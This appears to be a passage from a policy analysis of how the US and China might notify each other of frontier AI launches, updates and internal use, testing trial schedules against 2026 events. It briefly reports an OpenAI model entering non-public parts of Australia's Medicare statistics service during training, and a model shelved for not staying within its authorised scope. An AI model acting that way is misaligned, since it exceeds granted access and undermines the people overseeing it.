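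The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, contain a similar phrase. According to Mayer Brown, systems in use before the new deadlines fall under the Act only if they undergo significant changes in design.

Developers' own rules on when to test a model again are more specific. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that combines the European and Californian requirements, calls for quick tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles. The company also tests the model after each phase of post-training, before giving it new tools or opening it to more teams, and before relying on it for important internal work. If these tests reveal a material change, a full assessment follows. METR presents the document as an example, not an ideal.

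Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. A fourfold increase in effective compute met the test, as did six months' worth of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Because the comparison was with the last assessed model, small improvements added up across updates. Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and changes, such as publishing the weights, that make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable.

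| Rule | What calls for a new report or test | Who decides | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Safety justification "materially undermined" | Developer | Six months for its most capable models, with exceptions |
| SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" model | Developer, by its own published method | None for the public report; three months for summaries on internal use |
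| METR's template | Doubling of effective compute, post-training, new tools, wider access | Developer, at set points | Six months, as in the Code |
| Anthropic before February 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Developer | Six months in effect, if improvement is continuous |

Most of these triggers start a test inside the company. These tests can be frequent and take little effort because nobody outside has to react to them. Notices between governments should be much rarer. It would be reasonable for the company to test at each of METR's points and for its government to send a notice only when a test shows that the last assessment no longer holds.

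### More users and wider access

A model can reach more people without changing, but the number of users is a poor trigger for notification. If a rule required a notice each time that number doubled, a service that grew from one million users to the 500 million a week that ChatGPT had in April 2025 would have needed eight notices, even if its model never changed. The same rule would not require a notice when a few hundred skilled hackers gained access to a dangerous model. Companies also count users differently, and a programmer with one account may serve a million people through an app.

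Who may use a model is a better guide to whether a change is major than how many people use it. Outsiders can easily date and check each new stage of a release, and a model goes through only a few stages. The EU's Code lists changes in user access among the points at which a developer might test a model again. Moving from selected partners to general sale should count as a major change even if the weights stay the same.

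The five measures fail in different places.

| Measure | Changes it misses | False alarms | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version name | Any update under the old name | New names for old models | Very easy |
| Added training compute | New tools, harness, safeguards; cheap retraining | Costly training in harmless skills | Moderate, through a larger teacher model |
| Gain on an index | A jump in one skill that the average hides | Many with a one-point step, fewer with three | Moderate before launch, harder after it |
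| Last safety assessment no longer holds | Changes the developer wrongly thinks minor | Few | Easy if the assessment is vague |
| Wider access | Any change to the model itself | Few, if only new groups of users count | Hard |

### Medical devices and aircraft

Regulators faced the same problem with other products long before AI. American law requires the manufacturer of a medical device cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to submit a new application if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way. Under the FDA's guidance on software changes, a manufacturer may make many small changes without applying again. Each time, however, it should compare the device with the version the agency last cleared, not the most recent version, so that changes are assessed cumulatively, as in the examples above.

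Even this arrangement was slow for software that learns from data, since its makers want to retrain it regularly. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed manufacturers to have a plan for future changes approved in advance. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, a "predetermined change control plan" consists of a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, a company that sells software for flagging possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner and promise that no retrained version will miss more strokes than the current one. Retraining within the plan would need no new application. Using the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan.

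States could use the same idea to reduce the number of notices. In its first notice for a model, a state might announce monthly updates to the model's style and general usefulness, with no new tools for attacking computers. It would then send later notices only when the developer made changes outside that range. Reports under the Code of Practice already do something similar by describing how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ from the current one.

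Two features of the American system don't carry over. The FDA can refuse a plan, but a government receiving a notice has no veto, so a sender could announce a range so wide that every change fell inside it. Anyone with the right scans can also measure how well a stroke detector works, whereas a general-purpose model has no single job against which to judge an update. Secrecy is another problem, because a plan for the next six months would be useful to rivals. Companies may accept sending one to a regulator in Brussels, but they would object strongly if it went on to Beijing or Washington.

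Aircraft rules, unlike most AI rules, treat a change as major by default. Under American regulations, a change to an approved design is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect whether the aircraft is safe to fly. The company has to send the authorities technical evidence for a major change, while minor changes follow a simpler procedure. If a change is so extensive that the authorities would have to check almost the whole design again, the aircraft needs a new type certificate, the document that approves a design.

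Between these levels, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also decides whether a major change is "significant", which generally means that the altered aircraft must meet today's safety rules, not just those in force when the design was first approved. Under the regulation, the FAA must consider the change together with all previous relevant changes. Some changes are automatically significant, including any that invalidate the assumptions behind the original approval, a test very close to the one in the Code of Practice.

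The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a good definition of a major change isn't enough if officials receive the information in pieces. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017 as a changed version of one first certified in 1967. During development, Boeing altered flight-control software called MCAS so that it could also act at low speeds, and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other, so officials had difficulty recognising its full effect. If an AI developer sent its compute figures to one office, its test results to another and its list of new tools to a third, no official might see that the changes were dangerous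 in combination.

The aviation default is worth copying in a weaker form. A change to a notified model could be reportable unless the developer has grounds to call it minor, but most reportable changes would need only a line in a periodic list. Immediate notice of each one would overwhelm the recipient, since a developer can change a model far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft.

### Cumulative baselines, fixed dates and mixed rules

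A cumulative baseline gives the earliest warning of a large change, because notice is due as soon as the total change crosses the threshold. However, the developer has to keep a working copy of the baseline model and run it beside the new one on the same tests and harness, since a year-old score may come from a test that has since changed. If several versions descend from one model, the agreement must also specify which of them is the baseline. A sensible choice would be the most capable version already notified to the government. Otherwise, a developer could compare each new model with a weak one on another branch and claim the result was nothing new, or compare a specialised version with a strong one and hide what it gained.

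Reporting on fixed dates avoids arguments about which changes are major, and it stops developers from avoiding a report by splitting a major update into smaller ones. The Code of Practice requires an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market. A developer may skip an update if nothing about the model's abilities, behaviour or tools has changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed.

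*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, an industry submission in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, objects to this kind of schedule. It argues that assessments every six months are not based on risk and would take engineers away from safety work to write redundant documents. It proposes updates only after major shifts in a model's risks. The complaint about paperwork is fair for a model that hardly changes, and the Code's exceptions partly address it. But the proposal again depends on the word "major", and the company would decide what that means.

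The better objection to fixed dates is that they are slow. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the record on Epoch's index rose by an average of about 1.3 points a month. At that rate, it would rise by almost eight points between six-monthly reports and about four between quarterly ones. A foreign cyber defence agency might learn about a dangerous update half a year after attackers started using it.

A mixed rule would combine an early notice for large changes with a periodic list of everything else. For a model already notified, the early notice could fall due when any of these conditions is met:

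- its score has risen by three points since the baseline, or by an agreed amount on a separate test of cyber skills;
- the developer has added more than a third of the baseline's training compute;
- the last safety assessment no longer holds, judged against conditions the developer wrote down beforehand;
- a new group of users gets access.

The compute condition is the weakest of the four, but worth keeping as a check on the others. If a developer has added 40 per cent to a model's training compute and reports no gain in skill, the recipient has good reason to ask what the training was for. One update will often meet two conditions, and a single notice should then cover both. A drafter worried about the number of notices could start with only the safety assessment and new access conditions, and leave the numerical measures to the periodic list until both sides have some experience with them.

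The two parts of a mixed rule can interfere with each other. If every scheduled report resets the baseline, a developer that gains two points a quarter never reaches the three-point step, even though it gains eight points in a year. Each report would show only that quarter's two points. Only an early notice should therefore reset the baseline. The quarterly list would give both the change since the last list and the total since the last notice, so an official reading the second list would see a total of four points and know that a notice should already have arrived.

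## A trial schedule applied to events of 2026

Any duty to notify depends on what companies tell their own governments, because US officials can't warn China about a launch they haven't been told about.

### From the company to the foreign government

Lee and Hedlin write in their October 2026 article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that the leading American and Chinese developers don't currently supply the information that even an incident channel would need. No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Without such a requirement, the United States doesn't yet meet the precondition Paul Triolo described to VOA, that domestic reporting come before any shared threshold.

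The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies, doesn't close this gap. According to Lee and Hedlin, the companies promise to identify and fix safety problems, but the accord doesn't require them to notify a regulator or set deadlines for reporting. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, but it isn't a regulator, so another body would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules.

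The American government would also have trouble checking what it received. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, at $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, although British developers launched only one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers. A small budget hardly matters for checking a launch date, because the launch will confirm it. But if the American government told another government what a model can do, it would mostly be forwarding the developer's claims.

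The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create federal reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would require developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. A developer that deployed a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could publish the report later, but would still have to send it to a new under secretary of commerce by the time of deployment. Large developers would also send that official a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred.

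These duties would support some notices between states much better than others. A quarterly summary is frequent enough for a government that sends its own summaries quarterly. A report that appears at launch is too late for officials who owe another government three days' warning, though Congress could fix this by requiring developers to give the launch date a week ahead. The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, but the definition doesn't mention retraining. The criteria that the under secretary would have to write within 180 days might therefore determine whether a retrained model that keeps its old name needs a report.

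Another part of the bill would help with sudden withdrawals. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a version that would let the commerce secretary issue an order restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The US government could forward most of such an order to its allies, who in June had to learn from Anthropic why Fable 5 had been withdrawn.

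None of this is law. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after that. On 19 November, Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, released a summary of a rewritten version but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the form of the party's AI policy as unclear. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

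The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides the work among more offices. Lee and Hedlin name the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the planning commission, and the industry and science ministries. Some of these agencies lack technical skill, and many of the most experienced experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's best models. The CAC's filing system covers planned public releases but not internal use, although officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the most advanced models.

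Lee and Hedlin suggest a framework by the developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia as a possible template. It puts a model in a green zone if full publication is safe, a yellow zone if the model should be released in stages or offered only through an API while experts assess the weights, and a red zone if publication should wait for a review. If a Chinese company used these zones, its government's officials could start with the yellow and red models when deciding which doubtful cases to report.

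Companies can also inform a foreign government themselves. During internal training and evaluation in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients. The company reportedly learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after learning of it and more than two months after it happened.

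Australia received this message without any agreement between governments, and it came from the people who knew most about the breach. But OpenAI chose when to send it and what to include. Going through Washington would have been quicker only if OpenAI had told Washington sooner, which no federal law required. Even the 72-hour rule proposed in the FRONTIER Act might not have applied. The bill's list of critical incidents covers stolen or altered weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model. Of these, only loss of control might describe what happened in Australia.

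The direct route could work for planned launches too. A developer could send the same two lines to several governments at once, much as American companies already have to notify the European Commission of their largest models. This would be faster than diplomacy and wouldn't depend on Congress. But if a company sent nothing, the foreign government would have no promise from another state to rely on.

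### The design of a channel

Before Trump and Xi agreed in September on a communication channel between Washington and Beijing, Elmgren and Koh of IAPS, the think tank behind the reporting standard for internal use, had proposed how one might work. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* suggests that the State Department lead on the American side, with CAISI supplying the technical knowledge. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would lead with technical support from the CAC, or the CAC could lead.

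They prefer civilian hosts because military lines are disrupted most when relations worsen. One existing line, the Defense Telephone Link, also requires 48 hours' notice for a call. To keep the new channel working, officials would regularly use it for non-emergency exchanges, which could include notices of planned deployments.

The channel would be voluntary and would create no enforceable commitments. Elmgren and Koh consider this a strength because neither side would give up any advantage by joining. The channel would cover only incidents, which they define as discrete events in which an AI system endangers life or property seriously enough to require "an urgent large-scale response". The Medicare breach would probably fall short of that. They explicitly exclude slow problems such as gradual loss of performance and model drift, arguing that these need sustained work rather than an emergency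 call. States would therefore need another channel for the lists of cumulative changes discussed above.

IAPS has since proposed one that might work. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren describe a standing dialogue modelled on the agreement under which American and Chinese military officials consult about safety at sea. The two countries would use it to develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials and industry representatives would sit in its subgroups. A quarterly list of changes would fit easily into the routine exchange.

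Unlike Triolo, Elmgren and Koh think the channel should start before reporting inside both countries matures. They accept that this reporting is underdeveloped, but think that waiting for it may take too long. They are probably right about launch dates, since an official can get one by phoning the developer. That doesn't work for internal use, because an official can't ask about a model they don't know exists. On 17 November, EconoTimes still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

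### A narrow schedule and a broad one

The two schedules below are illustrations, and no government has proposed either. Each is an agreement in which the United States and China notify each other through the hosts that IAPS suggested. Both schedules cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations or containing at least two trillion parameters. Developers know a model's training compute and parameter count before launch. The parameter threshold is included to cover models like Kimi K3, which a compute threshold alone would miss.

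The narrow schedule requires states to notify each other of general releases and publications of weights. The broad schedule also requires quarterly summaries and includes a test for doubtful cases.

| Event | Schedule | Notice due | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release, when customers can sign up without an invitation | Both | 3 days before | The date and any groups excluded; the name and price stay sealed until launch |
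| First publication of complete weights | Both | 14 days before | The model's name and the date |
| Internal deployment | Broad | Within 30 days after each quarter | The share of research that models lead, as a range; their tasks; how often experts review their work; finished models withheld for safety reasons |
| Changes to a notified model | Broad | In the same summary | Gains in score, added compute, new tools and wider access, since the last summary and since the last notice |
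| Doubtful case with two "yes" answers | Broad | 3 days before outsiders get access, or within 14 days of the answers if the model is still internal, whichever is earlier | The answers, in one paragraph |

If outsiders are already using a system when the developer learns the answers, the notice is due within three days. A launch may happen up to four days late without a new notice, as under the 1988 missile agreement.

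Doubtful cases include a release to selected partners, a worrying internal deployment, a change to a notified model and a model just below the size limits. For these, the developer would answer four questions adapted from Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, and its government would send a notice if at least two answers were yes:

- With its safeguards off, can the system complete an agreed test of dangerous skill, such as a simulated attack on a hospital network, that no publicly available system can complete?
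- Have tests or events contradicted the developer's last safety assessment, judged by conditions it wrote down beforehand?
- Can people in other countries use the system, or can it act on computers there without a person's approval?
- Has the developer or a government restricted, delayed or withdrawn the system because of its risks?

The health version's questions about whether an event is serious or unusual proved the hardest to answer consistently, so the trial schedule replaces them with a skill test and a written safety assessment. It also replaces the question about travel and trade with one about restrictions, which outsiders can often answer from the news. The restrictions question could discourage a developer from restricting a dangerous model, but only slightly, because a restriction alone never triggers a notice.

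### The schedules at work

GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI planned to offer it to ChatGPT subscribers within days. Assuming its training used more than 10^26 operations, both schedules would have required a notice three days before subscribers got it. If they got it on the fifth day, the notice would have been due on the second, when the model was already in the news. Beijing would have learned an exact date instead of "within days", without Washington giving away anything of value.

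Under the broad schedule, the warning might have come earlier. If Astra passed the agreed skill test and OpenAI limited the first group of users because of the model's risks, two answers would have been yes. The notice would then have been due three days before the first organisations got access. A Chinese cyber defence agency could have used those days to install urgent updates. But Washington would have had to disclose an unannounced launch and confirm that the model was dangerous.

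Both schedules apply to Kimi K3 in the same way. The model is above the size limit, and Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, so China would have had to give notice by 13 July. Moonshot opened the model's API in mid-July, which would have required three days' notice, and one message could have covered both events. The US government would have had a few more days than readers of Moonshot's announcements to prepare for a model with modest cyber skills.

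Beijing would have taken a larger risk, because the United States could have put pressure on Moonshot during the two weeks. Officials in Washington are still hostile to such models. On 20 November, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

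The narrow schedule would not have covered Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic neither sold it generally nor published its weights. Under the broad schedule, Anthropic's internal use from 24 February would have appeared in the first-quarter summary, due by 30 April. That was 65 days after the internal use began and 23 days after Anthropic announced the model. Beijing would already have known from the announcement that the model existed, but would have learned from the summary how Anthropic used it.

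Under the four questions, a notice would have been due sooner. Because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for its hacking skills, the answers on dangerous skill and on restrictions would both probably have been yes. Washington would have had to send a notice within 14 days of those answers, and by 4 April at the latest, assuming the partners got access on the day of the announcement. This is the most useful notice in the trial and the most damaging to its sender. It would have revealed an American lead that the public knew nothing about, and shown foreign spies which company had it. Washington might also have failed to send it, since no federal rule required Anthropic to report the model.

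GPT-6.1 Astra also stays outside the narrow schedule, because OpenAI shelved it before a notice was due. Under the broad schedule, the third-quarter summary would have listed it as a finished model withheld for safety reasons. That summary would have been due by 30 October, about a month after newspapers reported the decision. If OpenAI's staff already relied on the model for their own work, the questions would also have applied. In that case, a notice would have been due by about the middle of October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, which probably contradicted the company's safety assessment, and OpenAI had shelved it.

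In either case the recipient would have learned whether OpenAI was using the model internally, which the newspapers didn't report. The United States would have given away little, because the embarrassing part was already public.

For the silent update, suppose a developer retrains a model that its government notified to other states a year earlier, and on 10 May 2027 puts the new version into use under the old name and price. The update adds 5 per cent to the training compute and one point to the model's score on a general index. But the new version can complete the simulated hospital attack, which no other public system can do. The narrow schedule doesn't apply, since there is no new release and nobody has published any weights.

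Under the broad schedule, whether and when the other government gets a notice depends on when the developer tests for that skill, if it does so at all. If it tests before launch, the answers on dangerous skill and foreign users are both yes, and the notice is due on 7 May. If it discovers the problem on 30 May, the notice is due by 2 June, after attackers have had the model for three weeks. If it never runs the test, the other government receives only the quarterly summary, up to 81 days after the update, with figures of one point and 5 per cent that would not worry an official.

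| Case | Narrow schedule | Broad schedule | What the recipient learns | What the sender gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 days before general release | The same, or 3 days before the first organisations if two answers are yes | The exact date, and possibly a warning about its skills | Almost nothing under the narrow schedule; possibly secret launch plans under the broad one |
| Kimi K3 | By 13 July, 14 days before the weights | The same | The date, slightly before the public | Time for American pressure on Moonshot |
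| Claude Mythos Preview | No notice | By 4 April at the latest; summary by 30 April | That an unusually dangerous model exists | A secret lead, and the name of the company that has it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No notice | Summary by 30 October; a notice by about mid-October if staff relied on it | Whether internal use continued | Little beyond what newspapers had reported |
| Invented silent update | No notice | 7 May if tested first, 2 June if discovered later; otherwise only the summary by 30 July | A new skill under an old name, if the developer found it | A weakness in a product already on sale |

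The narrow schedule covers two of the five cases, and in both the developer had already announced most of what the notice would contain. The broad schedule covers the other three, but its summaries come out after the news about Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. Only the four questions give real advance warning, and they are the part of the schedule that depends most on honest and competent testing by developers.

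### The case against signing anything

Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, warned against any formal agreement with China on AI. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* bases this argument on two treaties. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited battleship tonnage. Japan left the system in 1934, and the other signatories found they had spent years planning their fleets around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while the countries that obeyed the treaty held back.

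R Street expects an AI agreement to fail in both ways, because cheating would be easy to do and hard to detect. A model's parameter count does not track its capability, and R Street sees "no equivalent of naval tonnage" in AI.

A duty to notify avoids the first danger because it limits nothing. If China stopped sending notices tomorrow, American developers would have the same models, chips and plans as the day before, and their government would have lost only some warnings. Russia says it kept announcing missile launches after it stopped implementing a treaty that limited its weapons, which suggests that notices can continue after the limits lapse. Parameter counts are a poor measure of capability, as R Street argues, and both schedules use them. But a mistake in a notification threshold leads only to an unnecessary or missing message, not the loss of a weapon. R Street also accepts voluntary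 norms and crisis channels, and the narrow schedule could be a voluntary norm.

The example of biological weapons is harder to answer, because it concerns false confidence. A government that received reassuring summaries for two years might watch its rival's laboratories less closely. This is a much bigger problem for the broad schedule, because outsiders can't see internal use, whereas anyone can find a general release or published weights.

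R Street also worries that useful talks could drift into binding limits. An agreed test of dangerous skill and a range for automated research would both make such limits easier to set. The worry has some basis, because the draft agreement by MIRI researchers makes notification part of a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence too early. Americans who share R Street's view would have good reason to sign only the narrow schedule, if either.

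### False and late notices

Under the narrow schedule, a false notice is quickly detected. If Washington announces a launch for Thursday and nothing appears within the four-day window, Beijing knows the notice was false. Beijing can also see when a large model appears without a notice. A late notice is just as easy to detect, though it is nearly useless as a warning. Under the broad schedule, a government could understate its companies' automated research for years, and only a leak or an inspection would expose it.

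Honest officials can also be late because they aren't sure what to report. The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that a reportable "critical" incident still has no settled definition four years later. The broad schedule needs several definitions of that kind, including one for privileged internal work and one for a contradicted safety assessment. Under the narrow schedule, the two governments mainly need to agree on what "general sale" and "complete weights" mean.

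Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by The Straits Times, asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that AI agents inside its infrastructure weren't part of a deliberate attack. A record of routine notices might make that assurance slightly more believable. But the more notices states expect, the more a missing one can alarm them. If a developer had hidden a model from its own government, the other side might conclude that the government had hidden it.

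Each notice could therefore state when the government learned of the event. If a notice was late because the company had been slow to tell its government, the other side would know this and could ask for better domestic rules. A government could lie about the date too, but developers' public statements or their employees could expose the lie.

### The number of notices

If one notable American model in five qualified, as assumed earlier, the narrow schedule would produce about 12 American notices a year. China would send about two, judging by the four Chinese models that have passed two trillion parameters since mid-2024. One official could handle all of these notices part-time.

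The quarterly summaries add eight documents a year if each government covers all its developers in one summary. The four questions could add many more. Suppose ten developers each update one notified model five times a year, the rate at which OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and five of those 50 updates matter to other states. If the questions performed as Annex 2 did in the study of past outbreaks, they would flag nearly all of those five and about 28 of the other 45, producing about 33 notices a year, most of them false alarms.

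Officials can easily read 33 short paragraphs a year, but if they find nothing behind the first ten, they may stop taking the rest seriously. Measurable questions should work better than those in the health version, though nobody has tested them. Negotiators could also require that one of the two yes answers be to the question on dangerous skill. This would remove many false alarms and keep the early notice about Mythos Preview, but GPT-6.1 Astra would appear only in a quarterly summary, because the concern was its behaviour rather than a new skill. The objection barely weakens the case for the narrow schedule, which requires no judgement about danger.

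### Who carries the burden

Under the narrow schedule, the United States would file 12 notices and China two. Most Chinese developers publish weights, so they would have to give 14 days' notice, while an American company selling a closed model would have to give three. The longer period would mainly burden developers that don't open an API first. Chinese negotiators might ask for a shorter period in return for accepting a size limit that brings their models into the agreement.

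Whichever country is ahead loses more under the broad schedule. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel covered by VOA that the United States leads in AI and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, American summaries would be more useful to Chinese officials than Chinese summaries would be to American ones. Reporting in ranges and a month late reduces this loss, and so do the figures that Anthropic already publishes. China's more secretive developers would lose more from each summary, so the imbalance is smaller than the gap in capability suggests. It is still a serious problem, and McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

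Countries outside the agreement would get nothing from either schedule, though attackers could use the same models against them. Australia, where the Medicare breach happened, would not be a party. Each government could copy its notices of general releases and open weights to other states, because the information will be public within days. It could not do the same with summaries of internal use, which would leak sooner the more governments received them.
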